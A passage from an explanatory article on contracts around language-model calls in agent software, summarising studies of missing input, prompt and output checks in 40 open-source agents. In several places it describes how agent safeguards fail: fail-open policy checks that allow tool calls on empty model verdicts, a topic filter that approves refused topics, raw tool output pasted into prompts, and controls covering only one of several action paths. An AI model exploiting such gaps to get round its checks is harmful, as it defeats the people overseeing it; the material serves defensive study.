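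*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests postconditions against a sample of faulty programs, because nobody can test a contract against every possible one. The sample consists of about 24 broken versions of each of 420 methods from real Python and Java projects. A set of postconditions counts as complete if the original method satisfies all of them and every broken version violates at least one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct postconditions in 62.9% of attempts but complete ones in only 20.7%. GPT-5 wrote correct sets less often (48.3%) but complete ones more often (25.5%).

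For an existing agent, someone first has to work out what the contract should contain, because reading the code shows which checks are there but not which are missing.

### Contracts on calls to a model

The largest attempt to find the missing checks is a study by Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, call a language model. ToolGate puts a contract on each tool, whereas these contracts cover each call to the model. They have three phases:

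| Phase | What it limits | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call (precondition) | When the program calls the model, and with what input | The customer's message is not empty |
| In the request (prompt) | What the program asks of the model | "Choose one of these four tools" |
| After the call (postcondition) | Which replies the program acts on | The reply names one of the four tools |

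When the model's reply is a tool call, this postcondition works much like a precondition on the tool, since both apply after the model chooses the call and before the call takes effect.

These checks matter because the programs often act on the replies directly. Of the 917 kinds of output in the study, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code. Almost three quarters of those never reach a person.

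### How the study found missing constraints

Weng and colleagues used four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see:

1. The first read the code and described what each model call was for, without describing how the code did it.
2. The second saw only this description and listed the constraints the call needed. Each constraint had to prevent a failure that could really occur, reject no legitimate behavior, and not follow from the other constraints.
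3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

The second agent couldn't see the code because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its programmer overlooked. Three of the study's authors then made 17,428 judgments, reviewing some of the results in full and only a sample of others. Two worked independently, and the third settled their disagreements. They couldn't see the code either when they reviewed the expected contracts.

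Suppose the shop has a model judge whether a complaint is reasonable. The comparison might look like this:

| Expected constraint | What the shop's program does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint contains some text | Checks that the field exists, but allows a blank one | Partial |
| The prompt marks the complaint as the customer's words, not as instructions | Marks it | Satisfied |
| The reply is "accept" or "reject" | Checks only that there is a reply | Partial |
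| Any other reply goes to a person | Treats any other reply as "accept" | Conflicting |

A constraint can also be "missing", if nothing in the code corresponds to it, or "misplaced", if the code enforces it too late or too weakly. The shop's program has one check before the call and one after it, but it satisfies only one of the four constraints.

### Having checks and having enough of them

The checks in real agents are also usually incomplete. The programs run code checks both before and after the model call at 82% of the call sites. However, only 26 of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract (5.3%) satisfy all of it, and the median site satisfies a third of it.

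Overall, 63% of the expected constraints are unmet. The share is 72% for postconditions, 62% for preconditions and 47% for constraints in the prompt. Postconditions are unmet most often, even though programs often check replies, because the checks tend to cover a reply's form and not its meaning. For instance, a program may check that a reply contains a tool call but not that the program offered the model that tool.

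The 5.3% figure understates how complete the contracts are, because a single unmet constraint makes a whole site incomplete. If every site had five constraints and an independent 80% chance of meeting each, only about a third of sites would be complete (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 63% figure is a better measure of how much is unmet, but it depends heavily on whether partial checks count as met. Of all the expected constraints, 39% are partial, 15% missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced, so counting partial checks as met would lower the unmet share to 24%.

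Developers seem to take only slightly more care where the model's reply decides what happens next. At those sites, 61% of the expected constraints are unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

### Assurance levels

Two programs can state the same constraint and enforce it very differently. Weng and colleagues distinguish three assurance levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
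| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never checks | The prompt says "never refund more than the balance" |
| Code-checked | Code tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | `issue_refund` compares the amount with the balance |
| Capability-bound | The model has no means of breaking the constraint | The agent that answers delivery questions has no refund tool |

A constraint stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows planted instructions. Checking the constraint in code prevents these failures unless the check has a bug.

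Code or a capability limit enforces 78% of the constraints that the agents have, but 67% of the constraints in the prompt are only requests to the model. This is partly unavoidable, since no program can check an instruction such as "reason carefully". But about a quarter of the prompt-only constraints (268) concern only the form of the reply, which ordinary code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a group of agents that analyze stocks, asks a model for at most eight indicators with exact names. Its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

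When the expected contract required a capability limit, the program had one in only 25% of cases. In another 40% it relied on a code check, and in 8% on the prompt alone.

### The recurring gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 unmet constraints by cause, and ten patterns covered all but 12:

| Gap | Count | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | 34 | Continue does not check the prompt before calling the model |
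| Unchecked content | 253 | 34 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Partial format check | 249 | 32 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | 32 | CodeWhale does not tell the model that the user's request is data |
| Failure treated as success | 146 | 30 | Gemini CLI's optional policy check allows a tool call if the model's verdict is empty |
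| Unvalidated action | 138 | 28 | Goose accepts the names of tools it did not offer |
| Check on one path only | 101 | 28 | SWE-agent limits a reply to one action, but only for one type of reply |
| Faulty request assembly | 93 | 27 | PentAGI pastes raw tool output into the prompt |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | 27 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans as well as make them |
| Prompt-only check | 43 | 12 | Gemini CLI trusts the model's statement that nothing changed |

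The patterns are not clearly distinct. For example, an empty summary and an empty section look like the same mistake, but the table lists them in separate rows. The ranking is therefore less informative than the fact that each pattern occurs in at least 12 of the 40 systems.

Over-broad authority is probably the easiest problem to fix. If the planner only needs to make plans, the developer can remove the delete operation from its tools and then doesn't have to check for wrong deletions or ask the model to avoid them.

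Treating a failure as success is more dangerous in a check whose purpose is to stop something. Gemini CLI's policy check asks a model whether a tool call is allowed. The check allows the call if the reply is empty, if the code can't read it, or if the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but it reports "allow" instead, so neither takes effect.

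Other evidence suggests that agent projects often check only one of several paths to an action. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 of them, the agent could do similar things by several paths, such as editing a file with a file tool or a shell command. Of these, 142 had some form of approval or authorization, but a control on one path did not always cover the others. Like the 82% figure, these counts show only that a safeguard is present, not that it works. Only 8 of the 157 projects had tests with planted instructions or other hostile input.

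This gap can also arise when a developer misunderstands a framework's defaults. In OpenAI's agent tools, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. The company's documentation advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### STORM's topic filter

STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, has a filter that shows how a check of form can stand in for a check of meaning. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." or to answer "No." with one of four numbered reasons. Simplified, the code then does this:

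```python
if reply.startswith("No"):
    reject(topic)
else:
    approve(topic)
```

The table compares this with a stricter check that approves only the exact reply "Yes.":

| Model's reply | STORM's check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves | Approves |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects | Rejects |
| "no" | Approves | Rejects |
| "I can't help with that." | Approves | Rejects |
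| "Yes" (no full stop) | Approves | Rejects |

So STORM would approve a topic that the model refused to discuss. The programmer did handle some failures by making the filter reject the topic if the code raises an exception, but an unexpected reply doesn't raise one.

The stricter check produces a false block in the last row. A better program would ignore the punctuation and, if the reply was still unclear, ask again or refer the topic to a person. Even then, the code would show only that the model had approved the topic, and the model could be wrong. The shop's complaint assessor has the same limit.

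### Does the expected contract demand too much?

The 63% depends on a list of constraints that a model wrote, and models sometimes write constraints that are too strict. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 34% of them, the main fault was a condition that neither the code nor its documentation supported. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes specifications that are too strict and ones that are too weak. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that rejected correct answers. In another, paired numbers had to have no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

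Weng and colleagues tried to prevent excessive demands by requiring an example of a failure for each constraint. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, because a model can produce almost any text and almost any constraint would prevent some conceivable bad reply. The rule against rejecting legitimate behavior is a better safeguard. But the agent applied it to the written description of the call, which may leave out something the developers allow on purpose, like the missing lock that XStream's developers did not consider a bug.

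Many of the unmet constraints also make no difference to security, and the researchers set aside 83% of the gaps for this reason. In 303 cases, another check already stopped the bad value. The missing constraint contributed to a possible exploit in only 114 gaps (7%). Some of the other gaps may still matter to users, because they could make a run fail or lower its quality. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38 faults that the researchers triggered in testing.

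The study does not measure how many good replies the expected contracts would block. The researchers could measure this by turning the constraints into checks, running the agents on ordinary tasks, and asking the developers to judge each block. Until someone does this, the 63% is a good reason to review an agent's checks but not to enforce every expected contract.

### What the reviewers' agreement shows

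The reviewers agreed closely on the expected contracts. Their score was 0.95 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the more common Cohen's kappa, it was only 0.60. Both measures use the formula

agreement = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₐ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They differ in how they estimate pₑ. The following invented results for 100 constraints give almost the same scores as the study:

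| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 accepts** | 93 | 2 |
| **Reviewer 1 rejects** | 2 | 3 |

The reviewers agree on 96 of the 100. When two people each accept 95% of items, chance agreement under kappa is 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), which gives a score of 0.58. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 9.5% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), which gives 0.96.

Weng and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on nearly everything. That is reasonable, but the low kappa is still informative. In the example, the reviewers rejected seven constraints between them but agreed on only three of those. A high AC1 can therefore hide frequent disagreement about the doubtful cases, which matter most in deciding whether the contract is too strict. The familiar scale for kappa, where anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", also doesn't apply to the AC1 of 0.95,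 because the two measures are not comparable.

The reviewers also saw the model's answer before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggestions affected 410 people who labeled quotes from community conversations. Those who saw the suggestions largely adopted them, which made the model appear more accurate when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. Experts reviewing software constraints may be harder to influence than paid crowdworkers labeling subjective text, but two reviewers can still agree because both accepted the same plausible suggestion.

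*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a stricter procedure for a different labeling task, showing people the model's output only after they had made their own judgment. For contracts, two programmers could each write a list from the description alone, and the researchers could then compare those lists with the model's. The comparison would also show whether the model had left anything out, which is harder to notice when reviewing a finished list.

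The second agent could not see the code, but it could still learn about the implementation from the description, which the first agent wrote after reading the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for revealing too much. Excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point, so these leaks probably had little effect on the result.

### How far the results apply to other agents

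All 40 systems are open source and have more than 5,000 stars on GitHub, and the researchers examined one version of each. JARVIS, which dates from 2023, has 57 call sites and Codex has 2, so JARVIS counts about 28 times as much in a percentage of all call sites. JARVIS, STORM and Agent S together supply 26% of the sites. This imbalance doesn't seem to distort the main result, because the median system leaves 64% of its expected constraints unmet, almost the same as the overall 63%. The share ranges from 33% in the best system to 85% in the worst.

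Companies' private agents could have more or less complete contracts than these 40, none of which is a customer service agent. Many of the 40 run on a developer's own computer, where there may be no other service to refuse a bad action. A shop's agent works with a refund service that can check the balance itself, but an analysis of the agent's code alone would find no balance check and could count the constraint as missing.
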